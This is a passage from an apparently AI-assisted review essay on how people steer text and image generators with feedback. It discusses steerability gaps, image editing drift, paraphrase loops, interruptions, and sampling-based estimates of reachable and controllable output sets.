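Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two problems with a formula. Let r(x) be a score for how well an output x serves a person's goal, and let h be the output the person ends up with. X is the set of all possible outputs and S is the set of outputs the model can produce. If r*(X) and r*(S) are the best scores in those sets, then

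r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The left-hand bracket is the producibility gap, and the right-hand one is the steerability gap. Suppose the writer of the lighthouse story wants a cover picture, and a perfect one would score 10. If the model's best possible cover scores 9 and she ends up with a 6, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 3. A model with a wider range could raise her score by at most one point, while better steering could raise it by three.

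In practice nobody knows the 9, because finding it would mean searching through everything the model can draw. People's goals are also hard to put into numbers. Vafa and colleagues get around both problems by sampling an image from a model and asking a person to make the same model produce it again. The score is then

r(x) = −d(g, x)

where g is the goal image and d is how different two images look to human judges. The model has already produced g, so the best score in S is 0, the same as the best score in X. The producibility gap disappears, and the steerability gap is simply d(g, h), the difference between the goal and what the person got. If people had to copy a photograph instead, a poor result could come from either gap.

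A good steerability score means little unless we also know the model's range, since a model that could draw only one picture would be perfectly steerable. Vafa and colleagues showed a milder version of this effect by limiting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's random seeds, the numbers that fix the noise from which an image starts. With only one, two or three seeds instead of about four billion, people came closer to their goal images, but the model became worse at matching pictures made by other models.

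### Five attempts at the same picture

The main study covered ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers made 554 goal images from captions in a public dataset, and 277 participants tried to reproduce them. Each participant had five attempts at a goal and saw the result of every attempt before writing the next prompt. Other people then rated the results.

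Raters were unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts. They were very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%. They judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no progress. The rate ranged from 51% for one Stable Diffusion model to 74% for Photon-flash, but each model's figure has a standard error of four or five points, so part of that range is noise.

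Judges also chose whether each prompt better described the goal image or the image the model made from it. They chose the goal for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts. If both images fit the prompt equally well, the choices would split evenly, so the 54% is only slight evidence that the models ignored what people wrote. The 62% is stronger evidence and suggests that people's descriptions of the goal improved faster than the images did.

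This co-creation loop was limited because each prompt produced a new image from new noise, and the model received nothing from the earlier images. Participants could carry progress forward only in the wording of their prompts, so someone who got a vineyard right and the sky wrong couldn't keep that vineyard while correcting the sky. In a further survey, the researchers also let people choose the seed, but this made no significant difference.

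### How much of the progress is luck

Participants' best images scored 23% higher than their first ones on DreamSim, a program that rates the similarity of images roughly as people do. This gain may overstate their progress, because the best of four later attempts would beat the first 80% of the time by luck alone.

To estimate how much luck contributes, Vafa and colleagues took 100 of these sessions and gave each participant's first prompt to GPT-4o, which wrote more detailed versions without seeing the goal or any of the results. The researchers generated an image from each rewrite and kept the one closest to the goal, counting the improvement as zero if none beat the person's first attempt. This blind method achieved 52% of the human improvement with as many rewrites as the person had made, and 87% with 20 rewrites.

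About half of what looks like learning from feedback could therefore come from simply having more attempts. This estimate is rough. Extra detail may itself help, in which case the blind rewrites improved results by more than luck alone would have. People may also have changed their prompts less than GPT-4o did, in which case luck would have helped them less. Generating several images from the unchanged first prompt would be a cleaner comparison.

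On average, people made some real progress. In the main study, when participants left the seed to chance, the average similarity for the eight models that offer a choice of seed rose about 9%, from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth. Picking out the luckiest attempt can't explain this rise, because the averages include every attempt. But people may have improved by looking at the goal again and adding details they had left out, without learning much from the model's pictures.

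*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning et al., 2024) provides better evidence that the pictures themselves helped. In December 2023, the researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3 and gave them at least ten attempts to copy a target picture. Both groups could study the target, so systematic differences between their prompts must have come from what the models returned. The DALL-E 3 users wrote 24% longer prompts. When the researchers later ran both groups' prompts on DALL-E 3, the prompts from DALL-E 3 users produced pictures closer to the targets.

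This difference in prompts accounted for about half of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. The whole advantage was only 0.19 standard deviations, so better prompts contributed about 0.09. The targets came from stock-image sites, not from the models, so the study can't separate steerability from producibility.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. The rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, and it often added details that the target didn't contain. Blind rewriting did better in the study by Vafa and colleagues, who counted only the best of several rewrites, while Jahani and colleagues averaged over every prompt. Because blind rewriting adds variety, it can improve the best of several images even when it makes the typical one worse. It is therefore useful only to people who compare several versions and keep the best.

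### Reproducing a headline

Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with text. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in particular styles. Sixty-two people then tried to steer the models toward 118 of these rewritten headlines, again with five attempts each. Participants saw both the original headline and the goal, but couldn't use words that appeared only in the goal, so that they couldn't simply dictate it.

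Raters were very satisfied with fewer than one in five of the results. They judged the last headline closer to the goal than the first 47% of the time, with a standard error of three points, so on average five attempts brought no measurable progress.

One reason may be that accumulated instructions conflict, as the writer's requests for both drama and restraint did. In one participant's session, the goal was the headline "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the first result already included the phrases "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". In later prompts the participant kept all the earlier instructions and added conflicting ones, such as making the headline more artsy and then less scientific. The fifth headline included "A New Voice in Artistic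 Lineage" but neither of the earlier phrases.

The ban on certain words makes the task harder than ordinary writing, where a writer who knows the phrase she wants can type it herself. The result applies best to qualities that people recognise but can't dictate, such as a tone of voice.

### Choosing a direction instead of describing it

People can often see which of two pictures is closer to what they want, even when they can't describe the difference. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested a method they call image steering. The participant wrote one prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small open model from 2022, and the prompt stayed the same throughout. In each of the next four rounds, the system showed two variations of the current image, and the participant chose one of them or kept the current image.

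To make a variation, the system mixes the noise z behind the current image with new random noise ε:

z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The step size s lies between 0.1 and 1, and the denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. At s = 0.1 the mixture has a correlation of 0.99 with the old noise, so the picture should change little. At s = 0.5 the correlation is 0.71, and at s = 1 the system uses only new noise. Large steps help people explore before they switch to small ones to refine a picture that is nearly right.

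The researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to find a good step size for each round. Training with real people would have been expensive, so they used a simulated user that always chose the image DreamSim rated closest to the goal. The reward for a practice session was the gain in similarity from the first image to the last. Over 60,000 sessions, the program increasingly chose the step sizes that had produced the highest rewards, while still trying others whose value was uncertain. The simulated user needed the goal image to choose, but the program that set the step sizes never received it, so the program could also work with real users, whose goals exist only in their heads.

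The researchers then recruited 500 people to compare the methods. Some goals came from ordinary captions and others were geometric tile patterns, which are especially hard to describe. The gains are in DreamSim similarity between the first and last image:

| Method | Gain, ordinary images | Last image closer | Gain, tiles | Last image closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
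| Choosing among untrained suggestions | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing among trained suggestions | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

On ordinary images, people gained 2.1 times as much with the trained suggestions as with text, and on tiles they gained 2.5 times as much. The training's contribution to this is less certain, because on ordinary images the trained suggestions beat the untrained ones by 0.013, with a standard error of about 0.011.

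The comparison also favours choosing over rewriting prompts, because the researchers compared only the first image with the last. Someone who chooses can keep a good image, but each new prompt replaces the previous image, even if the new one is worse. A fairer test would let people who rewrite their prompts go back to their best result too.

Choosing between images did better even though it conveys far less information than a new prompt. With three options a round, four rounds of choices convey at most 4 × log₂ 3, or about 6.3 bits. But the number of bits only limits what feedback can achieve. Each choice moves the picture in a direction the person has seen and approved, while much of a written description may have no effect on the detail that is wrong.

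Choosing among variations also has a limit, because they all use the first prompt. If the writer's prompt for her cover doesn't mention the keeper, new noise is unlikely to add him. She could use words to settle what the picture contains, then choose among variations to settle how it looks.

*OnomaCompass* (Okamura, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a newer model. Eleven people explored material textures both by writing prompts for Google's image model Nano Banana and by browsing two linked maps, one of texture images and one of invented sound-words. They found the maps less demanding and less frustrating but rated prompting as more usable. These ratings measure the participants' experience, not how close they came to a target.

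### When different feedback leads the same way

A revision can follow a person's feedback and still move the work in a direction the person didn't choose. Abdulhai, White and colleagues studied this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the embeddings of the essays before and after revision.

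In the embedding space, the students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions. The models' revisions usually moved the essays further, and in much the same direction across essays and across all three models. The models' versions ended up in a region that contained no human essays. This happened whether or not the models had the expert's comments.

We can think of each shift as a sum:

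vᵢ = m + fᵢ

Here vᵢ is the shift of essay i, m is the part common to all essays, and fᵢ is the part due to the comments on essay i. The comments differed between essays, so if the models had done only what the expert asked, their shifts should have pointed in different directions, as the students' did. The models' shared direction suggests that m is large compared with fᵢ. Feedback can then affect where each essay ends up without removing the model's general pull, which is like the one Perez and colleagues measured in chains of rewrites.

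However, the evidence for a common direction comes mainly from arrows in two-dimensional plots, which leave out most of the dimensions in which the comments could have had an effect. Comparing a model's revisions of the same essay with and without comments, in the full embedding space, would measure fᵢ directly. The comparison with students shows how far and in which direction each revision went, but not how well it responded to the expert. The students may have made small changes partly because revising is hard work.

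How the comments affected the size of the shift depended on the instruction. When the models were told to revise only for grammar and received no comments, they shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding model. With the comments, the shift rose from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The experts had commented on claims and evidence as well as wording, so their comments probably conflicted with the instruction to revise only for grammar.

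Under another instruction, the comments lowered Gemini's shift from 0.347 to 0.312 but raised GPT-5 mini's from 0.240 to 0.294, as measured with a different embedding model. Abdulhai and colleagues call this instruction "minimal", but its prompt was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so the large shifts aren't evidence that models ignore requests for small changes. The models still added emotional language with the comments, but less than they did without them.

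A small edit can still reverse an argument. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar revision, Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which the new reason contradicts. An embedding may hardly change after such an edit, as with the earlier sentences about research grants, so the author has to read the revised text.

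Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and offered 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who let the model write much of the text were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than people without access. They also felt that the essay was less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with it. People who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without access.

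Participants decided how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may simply have relied on it more. But the result fits the comparison of revisions. A writer who wants to keep her own direction can ask the model for comments and make the changes herself.

### Looser goals and newer systems

Few people use an image model to copy a picture they already have. Many different covers might satisfy the writer, and a loose goal is easier to reach than an exact copy, so the 60% rate of unsatisfactory attempts probably overstates how often people fail in ordinary creative work. Some users don't want an exact match. In *When Teams Embrace AI* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), 18 students and recent graduates worked in pairs to design a stage with the image generator Midjourney. They wanted unexpected inspiration from it more than pictures that matched what they had imagined.

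In other ways the copying task is easier than real work. The participants could see a goal image that never changed, while the writer has only a vague idea of her cover and may change her aim as she works. The results therefore apply most directly to work with a fixed and visible target, such as matching a client's reference picture. They also describe only what people achieved in five attempts, and some other sequence of prompts might have come closer to the goal.

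The models in the main studies date from 2022 to 2024, and many current systems can edit an existing picture. The writer can now ask for a colder sky and expect the lighthouse to stay where it is. This removes the biggest handicap of the copying experiment, provided each edit leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. In one example from *Agent Banana* (2026), however, Google's Nano Banana Pro distorted the details of a sofa cushion that the instruction hadn't mentioned.

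In *MTEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested image editors on 100 sequences of eight edits, applying each edit to the previous result. A vision-language model gave every image two scores from 0 to 10, one for how well the latest edit followed its instruction and one for how consistent the image still was with the original, apart from the changes requested so far.

| Model | Instruction, edit 1 | Instruction, edit 8 | Consistency, edit 1 | Consistency, edit 8 |
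|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 | 8.83 | 9.79 | 7.51 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 | 7.99 | 9.58 | 6.80 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 | 7.11 | 8.72 | 5.81 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 | 6.38 | 9.60 | 4.52 |

The scoring method exaggerates the decline but can't account for all of it. Once either score falls below 6, Chen and colleagues set both scores to zero for the rest of that sequence. No edit can score more than 10, so Nano Banana Pro's average of 8.83 means at least 88% of its sequences had not failed before the eighth edit. Among those sequences, the average consistency was at most 8.5, down from 9.79 after the first edit. The best current editors therefore carry out a single change very well, and the main difficulty is keeping everything else unchanged. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) likewise found that all the editors it tested preserved backgrounds much less well over several turns than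 in a single edit.

*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) explains why image quality can decline over a long editing session. Developers usually train editors on pairs of input and target images, but in these sessions the editor works on its own output. Each edit introduces small flaws, which later edits preserve and add to. In one 15-turn sequence, ten instructions told the editor FLUX.2 Klein to keep the image as it was, but the image gradually lost detail and its colours shifted.

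Dorfman and colleagues reduced the problem by training the editor on sequences of ten of its own edits. A second model guided the training, working from the original image and a single instruction that combined all the edits so far, so it didn't inherit the accumulated flaws. A user can similarly ask for all the accepted changes to the original picture in one prompt, much as Laban and Hayashi advise for text. But the model then makes every change again, so a sky the user liked may come out differently.

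Chen and colleagues wrote all the instructions in advance, so their scores measure how well a model carries out edits, not whether a person with a goal would reach it. A person could notice the damaged cushion and return to an earlier version, or fail to find words for what is wrong. Researchers could measure the steerability gap of current editors by repeating the copying task with direct editing and including a control group that edits the picture without seeing the goal.

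## Disrupting: breaking a pattern

To redirect a piece of work, a person needs to know what she wants instead. Sometimes she knows only that she doesn't want more of the same. A writer with ten nearly identical drafts about loneliness, for example, may need to see a different kind of draft before she can say what she would prefer.

### When a correction isn't enough

A correction works well when the person can name the fault and the rest of the draft is worth keeping. It works less well against repetition, because each new version adds another copy of the pattern to the context. If the writer complains about the loneliness, all ten lonely drafts are still in the context. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies, including Laban and colleagues' study of split instructions, that models may rely too heavily on wrong turns already in the conversation.

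A cliché can appear in the first draft. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They described two groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers. The rest used many different comparisons, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Much of this variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. The models can produce alternatives, but a person who takes the first answer will rarely see them. Neither study established how often people would choose the river.

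An early idea can also limit later ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model listing ideas for fitness products. If an early idea is a device that tracks progress, later ideas may keep coming back to tracking.

People get stuck in a similar way, which psychologists call fixation. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), when entrants in a design contest can see the leading entries, their work is better on average but less original than in blind contests. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes one experiment in which generative AI reduced fixation and another in which AI images increased it. In the second experiment, some of the fixation moved from the original examples to the AI's images, so breaking a designer's fixation on one idea can leave her fixated on another.

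### Attempts to break the paraphrase cycle

Wang and colleagues tried several ways to stop their models from alternating between two phrasings. They chose one of four prompts at random in each round, switched among four models, and raised the temperature from 0.6 to as much as 1.5. The alternation continued in every case. The four prompts were nearly the same, asking the model to paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish the text. Higher temperatures only made the versions differ more, and temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense.

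Other changes weakened the cycle, as measured by the periodicity score τ, which is 1 when every version repeats the one two rounds earlier:

| Change | τ without it | τ with it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt demanding varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms (5% of the text per round) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting at random (5%) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words (5%) | 0.77 | 0.62 |

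Wang and colleagues infer that changes to structure disturb the cycle more than changes to single words. But if they measured the texts after editing them, the edits themselves could explain much of the fall, since two versions with different random edits to 5% of the text already differ by roughly 10%.

In another attempt, the model also received the previous version and had to write something different from both that and the current one. The cycle grew from two steps to three, because after versions A, B and C, the next one only has to differ from B and C, so it can be A again. A writer who asks only for "something different from the last two" drafts could likewise get back the one before those.

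Wang and colleagues recommend sampling several paraphrases in each round and passing on one at random instead of the most probable. Passing on the least predictable one weakened the cycle more, but it also changed the meaning more. Someone choosing among a model's variants could get some of the same effect by not always taking the smoothest.

The researchers also used paraphrases as extra training data for a program that sorts news articles by subject. Its accuracy was 83.1% without them, 83.8% with the most predictable paraphrases and 84.4% with the least predictable. They attribute the gain to the weaker cycle, but the periodicity scores (τ) printed beside these results are 3.38 and 4.15, and τ cannot exceed 1.

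### Why random variation can change so little

In the two-basin example, suppose a story rests at −1 and every turn adds a random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without a pull back toward −1, these variations would add up to a standard deviation of 1 after 25 turns. With the pull, a deviation of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.06 by the next turn, so the variations hardly accumulate. A single variation would have to be five times the standard deviation to reach the boundary at 0. Several large variations in a row could also reach it, but only if they mostly pointed the same way.

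Raising the temperature probably has this kind of effect on a paraphrase loop. It makes unusual words more likely, but the next rewrite tends to replace them with ordinary ones.

Random outside text may also do little. In Kaplanski's text-continuation loops, unlike in his simulated dialogues, off-topic insertions changed the final cluster no more often than chance. Inserting 200 tokens of text written to look like a natural part of the loop changed the final cluster in 54% of runs.

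A person can also ask for a different idea instead of adding randomness. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor request on 12 topics. In one, they told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose another approach. In another, they gave it the role of a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with these two rewordings. However, the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which may be due to chance. The answers' embeddings became much more varied, so some of that variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

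### Changing the subject

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, tested which part of an interruption matters. Language models without chat training continued a single opening sentence for 4,500 tokens, with a penalty on recently used words to prevent literal repetition. Every 300 tokens, the program inserted something into the text. Claude Opus 5 then rated short passages of the models' own writing for surprise, from 0 to 10. These are the results for the main model, Qwen3-30B:

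| Inserted every 300 tokens | Average surprise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.60 |
| A paragraph break | 1.47 |
| "And so, as before," | 1.08 |
| A new subject, with the earlier text kept in the context | 2.90 |
| A new subject, with only the opening sentence kept | 3.75 |

A typical new subject was "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". The pause alone had no detectable effect. Removing the earlier text increased the surprise further, which fits the advice to leave a bad conversation and start a new chat.

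The new subjects came from a fixed rotation of four phrases, which created another cycle because the model often copied what it had written the last time a phrase appeared. With interruptions every 150 or 300 tokens, 65% to 80% of the passages that followed were mostly copies, and the judge often couldn't see the original. The gain in surprise was nearly as large when Ono Filho left the copies out, but it is still better to use a new phrase each time. The writer could open a new chat with her first request and add that the supply boat arrives a day early, then use a different event for the next attempt.

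### Alternating exploration and consolidation

Tacheny suggests combining his two kinds of loop, so that an exploratory step introduces something new and a contractive step then makes it coherent. The exploratory step could also use a high temperature and the contractive step a low one. He presents this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

In his own results, the negation loop moved far from the original sentence, while the paraphrase loop preserved most of the meaning it received. A paraphrasing step after a negating step would therefore polish the new idea without bringing it closer to the person's request. To do that, the consolidating instruction would have to include the request.

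Ono Filho tested a loosely related scheme. Every 150 tokens, a judging model assessed the latest passage. The program let the text continue if the passage was both surprising and coherent, and changed the subject if it wasn't. The text continued in 40 of 300 cases, but the results were no better than with interruptions on a fixed schedule. Because the scheme continued good passages instead of revising them, it does not settle whether Tacheny's proposal works.

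A simpler way to separate the phases is to explore ideas before there is much text for the model to imitate. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* recommends asking for short titles first, because a title has fewer words to constrain the next idea than a full description does. The writer could ask for twenty one-line premises and develop only one.

Another approach is to let one part of the work change while another stays fixed. Wang, Jiang and Lyu (2026), in *One Kiss*, describe a comics program in which users sketch the panel frames and set the mood by pairing a keyword with an emoji. The program keeps four scores, for romance, tragedy, chaos and mystery, and updates them at each panel:

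Sₜ = 0.8 × Sₜ₋₁ + β × (W_keyword + W_emoji)

S is the list of scores, the W terms are the contributions of the keyword and the emoji, and β ranges from 1 to 3, giving rarer keywords more weight. When a score passes a threshold, the program adds matching style instructions, such as high-contrast shadows for tragedy. An input loses about half its influence after three panels, so the style can change gradually. Every request also includes a fixed description of the main character to keep the character recognisable.

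Six people each made a six-panel comic that was meant to drift from a neutral tone into a genre of their choice. Two of the program's creators judged that all six comics had reached the chosen genre by the fourth panel. This was redirection, because the participants chose the genre, but the ambiguous emojis also caused small disruptions. One participant paired a clown with rain and got a surreal, distorted background, which they kept as a plot twist. The setting was harder to change. After one user chose "Coffee Shop" as the first keyword, later panels stayed in the coffee shop even though the story had moved on. With six participants and no comparison program, the study can't show whether the emojis worked better than ordinary prompts.

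### When to interrupt

A badly timed interruption can break a person's concentration as well as the pattern. In *Breakdowns for Human-Machine Creative Reflexivity*, Bossema, Ben Allouch and Saunders (2026) looked at how human coaches handle this risk. They paired four experienced art teachers with 12 older adults for 20-minute drawing sessions without AI. They use "breakdown" to mean a moment that interrupts the flow of work, such as a hesitation, a material behaving unexpectedly or a lucky accident.

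The coaches mostly waited for a breakdown before stepping in, and most often spoke after the participant had finished a drawing action. When one participant said the drawing was becoming a mess, the coach replied, "But an exciting mess, look at that!" and pointed to patterns in it. In another session, the coach said little while the participant hesitated, looking for ideas and arranging objects, which the researchers call "strategic silence". Coaches often softened a suggestion afterwards, with remarks such as "Well it can be anything", to leave the decision with the participant.

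Coaches sometimes caused a breakdown themselves. One coach remarked that a drawing looked like a jellyfish. The participant paused, accepted the idea and stopped drawing so as "not to lose that jellyfish".

So far, Bossema and colleagues have analysed only two of the 12 sessions in detail. They report what these coaches did, but don't compare how the drawings or the participants fared under other kinds of coaching. A chatbot that followed the coaches' example would offer an unexpected alternative after the writer finished a draft and keep quiet while she was still searching, but whether this would help her is untested.

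### The case for some uncontrollability

Hauhio (2024), in *Enhancing Human Creativity with Aptly Uncontrollable Generative AI*, argues that a tool which always did what people had in mind would leave all the exploring to them. Three coefficients describe how far a tool departs from this. Let A be the set of outputs from a session, C the outputs that fit the goal the person stated at the start, and V the outputs the person finds valuable. The vertical bars count the members of a set, and ∩ means "in both sets":

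control = |A ∩ C| / |A|

value = |A ∩ V| / |A|

meaningful control = |A ∩ C ∩ V| / |A|

Suppose the writer generates 20 covers for her story. Twelve show what she asked for, eight are good, and five meet both criteria. Control is 0.6, value is 0.4 and meaningful control is 0.25. The difference between value and meaningful control, 0.15, comes from the three good covers that she hadn't asked for.

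Hauhio argues that outputs like these three can change what the person wants and teach her what the tool can do. The tool still has to respond to her to some extent, or her own ideas would play no part. "Aptly uncontrollable" refers to this balance. Hauhio measured no tools, and accepts that control is generally important because every extra attempt takes money and energy. Unpredictability that only makes the outputs worse has no benefit.

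Hauhio also links the argument to serendipity, which requires chance, a valuable result and a person able to recognise it. But recognising a surprise is of little use if the person can't keep it, and a bad surprise does lasting harm if she can't return from it. Suppose the writer's current cover is worth 6 points to her, and a random break produces covers worth 5 on average, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2:

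- If the new cover replaces the old one, she loses a point on average.
- If she can keep either but can't tell which is better, a random choice gives her 5.5.
- If she can keep either and always recognises the better one, she averages 6.4.

Doubling the standard deviation to 4 raises the last figure to about 7.1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Less predictable tools therefore benefit people who can judge the results and go back. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) applies programmers' version control to exploratory chats, so that a failed experiment doesn't have to spoil the main conversation.

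### What a break costs

Even a successful break can damage the work as a whole. In Ono Filho's study, interrupted texts did badly when the judge read them in full instead of in short passages. When the subject changed every 150 tokens and the earlier text stayed in the context, the score for surprise over the whole text fell from 1.40 without interruptions to 0.10, and the score for development fell from 1.10 to 0.30. The texts read as a series of restarts. Removing the earlier text from the context improved the results, but no version scored above 2.5 out of 10 on any measure of the whole text.

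In a similar test on a programming problem, packing items into as few bins as possible, the model produced 5.1 different working solutions per run with interruptions and 1.8 without. The best solution was no better, though, and the loop had no step for selecting good solutions and building on them.

Starting over can also undo earlier decisions. In her new request, the writer can list the changes she already accepted, but the more of the old draft she specifies, the more of its pattern she may bring back.

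She also can't choose where a break leads. When Kaplanski's continuation loops kept their full history, inserting 1,500 tokens moved the text out of its original cluster almost every time, and 75% to 80% of runs were still outside it at the end. Only 51% ended in the cluster where they had first landed, and with 2,000 tokens only 32% did. Part of the difference is because the first measurement was mostly of the inserted text. After 50 more steps, the figures were 53% and 46%. A large enough break usually gets the work out of its old pattern, but about half the time the work ends up somewhere different from the first new version.

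## Which outputs feedback can reach

A writer who has corrected, restarted and interrupted a story and still can't get what she wants may be asking for a story that this kind of feedback can't produce, however she gives it. Control engineers check which states a system's inputs can produce before they design a controller, because even the best controller can't bring the system to any others. Cheng and colleagues adapted this check to generative models. Their method needs many sampled dialogues and a way to measure the outputs, but no access to the inside of the model.

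### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

In the notation of the loop equations, the reachable set is

R(c₀, I, n) = { ζ : some interventions ι₀, …, ιₙ₋₁ from I give ζₙ = ζ }

Here c₀ is the starting context, I is the set of interventions the person may use, n is the number of turns and ζ is a value of the readout. If the person may type the story herself, every story is reachable, so studies of reachability leave that option out of I.

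The controllable set contains the values that can be reached from every starting context. A single start that cannot reach a value excludes it, so Cheng and colleagues also define an α-controllable set, which contains the values that can be reached from at least a share 1 − α of starts. In their example, a conversation begins with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing, and the user then asks for a sentence of a certain length. Suppose lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can each be reached from only three of the four openings, though not always the same three. These lengths then belong to the 0.25-controllable set but not to the controllable set.

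Calibration is how closely the output matches the request. A model might write a very formal story when asked for a casual one, and a casual story when asked for a formal one. Both kinds of story are reachable, but a user who doesn't know about the reversal will get the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues measure calibration by the average error and by two correlations between request and output. One correlation measures whether higher requested values lead to higher output values, and the other measures whether the relationship is a straight line.

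At a high enough temperature, a language model can in principle produce any sequence of tokens from any start, but a given sequence may be too rare to be useful. In *Taming AI Bots*, an early formal treatment of the subject, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) therefore call a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it with near certainty. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot can be steered to any meaning, and warn that an adversary could do this too.

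The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Soatto and colleagues assume that a well-trained model's map from one meaning to the next is effectively invertible, so that a suitable prompt exists for every meaning, which is most of what they set out to show. They also model the user and the chatbot as taking turns after every token, whereas a real user has to wait for a whole draft.

### Estimating the sets by sampling

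Nobody can write down a model's reachable set, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Draw a starting context at random.
2. Run m dialogues from it with randomly drawn interventions, and record the readout at the last turn.
3. Take the values that came up as the reachable set for that start.
4. Repeat this for k starts and keep only the values that came up from every one of them.

A continuous readout such as formality, scored from 0 to 1, has infinitely many values. The method therefore divides the range into N bins and accepts a value if a sampled output comes within a chosen margin of it. With a margin of 0.1, formality has ten bins.

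The number of dialogues needed for each start is

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

where p is the smallest probability that the method should detect, and δ is the accepted chance of missing a bin. If random interventions land in a bin with a probability of at least p, all m dialogues miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any of the N bins is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and setting this equal to δ gives the second term. For N = 10, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 104 dialogues. In a check with the small model Gemma3-4B, about 40 were already enough, so the bound is cautious.

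The number of starts needed is

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. A value that fewer than 90% of starts can reach has less than a 0.9ᵏ chance of being reached from all k sampled starts. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the formula gives k = 57, so that chance is below 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.25%.

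The two steps also have to succeed together. If δ_R is the chance of an incomplete reachable set at any one start, the guaranteed joint confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ. An error rate of 5% per start sounds acceptable, but over 57 starts it leaves almost no confidence:

| δ_R | Dialogues per start | Dialogues in total | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | about 5% |
| 0.0009 | 182 | 10,374 | about 90% |

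Raising the confidence from 5% to 90% takes fewer than twice as many dialogues, because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ_R. Cheng and colleagues released software that sets δ_R and δ_C to minimize the total. By the same formulas, a joint confidence of 95% takes about 12,400 dialogues.

The estimate can still leave out values that belong in the α-controllable set. If 95% of starts can reach a value, it belongs in the set for α = 0.1, but the chance that it comes up from all 57 sampled starts is at most about 0.95⁵⁷, or 5%. Cheng and colleagues state that their method has no such false negatives, but this holds only for values that every start can reach. A small estimated set may therefore mean only that a few starts were difficult. Amo Alonso and Pavone restate the method with a more lenient rule that keeps a value if it comes up from at least 90% of the sampled starts, but they leave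 the required number of starts unchanged. With 57 starts, a value that only 89% of starts can reach would pass about 39% of the time.

The theorem about starts also has a gap for rare values. Suppose a value comes up in 4% of dialogues from half of the starts and in 6% from the other half. With p = 0.05, only the second half count as reaching it, so it isn't in the α-controllable set. But 182 dialogues from either kind of start will nearly always produce it, so the method will include it. This error does little harm because the value did come up each time.

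### Formality in five turns

The main experiment used three small language models with 3 or 4 billion parameters each: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Each dialogue began with an unrelated opener that another model had written. A program then asked for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality, and a trained classifier scored its formality. If the score was off, the program replied that the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. This feedback was more precise than a person would normally give.

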